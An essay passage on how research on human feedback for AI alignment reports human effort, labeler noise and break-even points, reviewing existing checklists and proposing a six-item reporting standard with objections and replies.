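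*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) found that the best way to rank 100 items depended on the number of comparisons. A method modeled on chess tournaments, which keeps pairing items whose order is uncertain, did best up to about 15,000 comparisons, but beyond that, comparing every item with every other and counting wins did better. The tournament method must also wait for the answers to one round before it can choose the next pairs. Shlegeris separates this kind of delay from the amount of work, because an AI agent may have to wait until someone reviews its last action.

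The comparisons were all simulated, and the paper is unclear about how noisy its labelers were. According to the text, an item 100 points better than another wins 64% of the time, but the printed formula gives 56%, so the exact crossing point is doubtful. People would also probably take longer over the tournament's pairs, which are chosen to be close.

Two systems that perform about equally well at one level of human help can differ at another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. One needed people to review 39.2% of its work to reach 76% reliability, while the other needed 29.6%.

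Researchers can draw a rough curve by asking each judge for an answer after 5, 10 and 20 minutes, for example. This takes little extra work, but an early answer may influence a later one, so giving separate groups different time limits is safer. Each point has its own uncertainty, and a curve that doesn't show it looks more certain than it is. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026), which concerns curves of AI performance against computation, recommends a band wide enough to contain the whole curve with a stated probability. If the bands of two protocols overlap around the point where their curves cross, a paper comparing them should give a range of budgets for that point.

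### Four different claims

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Fewer simulated queries | Counts of answers from a script or an AI model |
| Fewer human labels | Counts of answers from people in both arms |
| Less human time | Timings of people in both arms, with set-up included |
| Better oversight per hour | The share of known faults that people catch in equal time, at stated budgets |

A protocol can need fewer human labels without saving human time. In the invented comparison, the guided protocol needs 48% fewer labels but only 24% less time. For a target one tenth the size, it still needs 48% fewer labels but takes 28% more time. Neither the label counts nor the times show whether people would catch more of an AI system's faults in an hour, because the target was a trained model.

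Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos write in their abstract about balancing alignment quality with human workload, but their experiments had no human participants, so the results support only the first claim in the table. "Fewer simulated comparisons for the same accuracy" would have been a fair and still interesting summary.

### Existing checklists and their uptake

Several checklists cover parts of what a reader needs. *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) is a long form for describing experiments in which people evaluate AI-written text. It has questions about the evaluators' expertise, training, pay and time limits, what they saw, and whether the researchers already knew them. Organizers of two series of replication studies, ReproGen and ReproNLP, have used HEDS forms to make sure that each replication matched the original. Like the two standards in the previous section, the form covers one experiment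 at a time.

The closest model comes from medicine, where researchers have long compared treatments by cost and benefit. *Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards 2022 (CHEERS 2022) statement* (Husereau, Drummond and colleagues, 2022) lists 28 items. Under this standard, authors should report every input with its uncertainty and describe how that uncertainty affects the findings. The break-even table does most of this. The earlier version of CHEERS was popular but often misused. Of 50 sampled articles that cited it, only 42% used it appropriately, and some treated it as a way of scoring a study's quality.

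Some conferences make a checklist compulsory. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, warns that papers without its checklist "will be desk rejected" (reproduced in *Foundation Cures Personalization*, 2024). But compulsory questions don't guarantee informative papers. For *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues used an AI model to extract details of 2,667 labeling tasks from 1,603 language-research papers. The papers gave the number of labeled items for 86.0% of tasks but described the labelers' training for only 18.7%. Reporting was already improving before the main language-research conferences introduced a checklist in 2022. It improved more slowly afterwards, possibly for reasons unrelated to the checklist, and the researchers found no sign of a substantial jump.

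There is little evidence on whether AI developers have adopted *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the standard for their safety reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports against the standard and found that they included many details inconsistently. Those reports date from spring 2025, before STREAM came out that August, so they show what developers did without it.

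### A proposed standard

None of these checklists combines human effort, error rates and break-even points for two feedback protocols. The six items below are new and draw on evidence from this and earlier sections, and no journal or conference has adopted them. The right-hand column gives a minimum version for teams with little money.

| Item | Full version | Minimum version |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption sheet | Every row for every arm, marked as measured, assumed or not reported | The same, with blanks left blank |
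| Common unit of effort | Human minutes with set-up included, plus pay and workload | Rough timings of 20 answers per arm |
| Noise | Error rates measured in each arm, with ranges | A range borrowed from a named study |
| Expertise | The same labelers in both arms, or a swap test | A sentence on who labeled in each arm |
| Human check | People repeat the simulated comparison that matters most, including the strongest rival | None, but the abstract states that labelers were simulated |
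| Break-even points | One assumption at a time, two together, and the pilot's uncertainty | Break-even error rate and time per answer |

The sheet should also give a reason for each choice. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that developers often give only partial reasons, or none, in their technical reports for how they selected and instructed labelers.

### Objections to the standard

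Small research groups could reasonably say that they don't have the resources for this. Shimorina and Belz (2022) called the work of filling in an earlier HEDS form "substantial", and that form covered only reporting, which takes less work than measurement. In the invented comparison, the pilot would take 47 hours of labeling to protect a saving of 72 hours, so a team with a single project might do better to pick a protocol and start.

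For that team, I think the objection is right. A published claim is different because many other teams may act on it, and they can't easily reconstruct what its authors left out. Kunilovskaya and colleagues estimate that extracting and agreeing on the details of 72 labeling tasks by hand cost about €6,300 in staff time, or almost €90 a task, and many details were still missing. Authors can record these details for far less while the study is running. Belz and Thomson add that their form takes much less time after the first use. The minimum version would need 47 minutes of labeling in the invented example, and calculating the break-even points takes only a spreadsheet.

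Another objection to using the same kind of people in both arms is that protocols are designed for different people. Nobody would hire lawyers to pick the better of two drafts if students could do it, so an experiment with lawyers in both arms would compare a real protocol with one that no developer would use. A buyer wants to know which combination of protocol and people works better for the money.

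That is a good argument for comparing packages, and the standard allows such comparisons as long as the claim is about the package and the cost includes the cost of the people. If guided labeling in the invented example needed better-qualified labelers, it would be cheaper only if they earned less than 1.32 times the plain labelers' hourly pay. A claim about the protocol alone still needs matched labelers.

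Researchers who work on future risks have a stronger reason to resist a requirement for human studies. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) pointed out that no AI system then broadly exceeded human abilities, so researchers had to construct a substitute. It proposed tasks on which specialists succeed but unaided people and current AI systems fail. Such tests are deliberately artificial, as are perfect simulated labelers. Requiring a human study early in research could cause good ideas to be abandoned.

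An early paper can meet the standard with an oracle if it claims only to need fewer simulated queries and reports the error rate at which its advantage disappears. The next team then knows what to measure in people. Without that number, researchers can spend a long time developing a method before anyone discovers how much real labels differ from the oracle's. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) checked human preferences for two simulated tasks in which a robot hand manipulates a pen, and found that they contradicted the official reward 60% and 55% of the time. In a separate test with artificial noise, the paper's method lost much of its lead as the error rate approached 50%.

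The paper treats the human disagreement as noise, but people who were guessing would contradict the reward only about half the time. If the sample was large enough to rule out chance, a 60% rate of disagreement suggests that they were judging by something the reward leaves out. No random error rate would have reproduced that, so someone has to collect judgments from people before a method goes into use.
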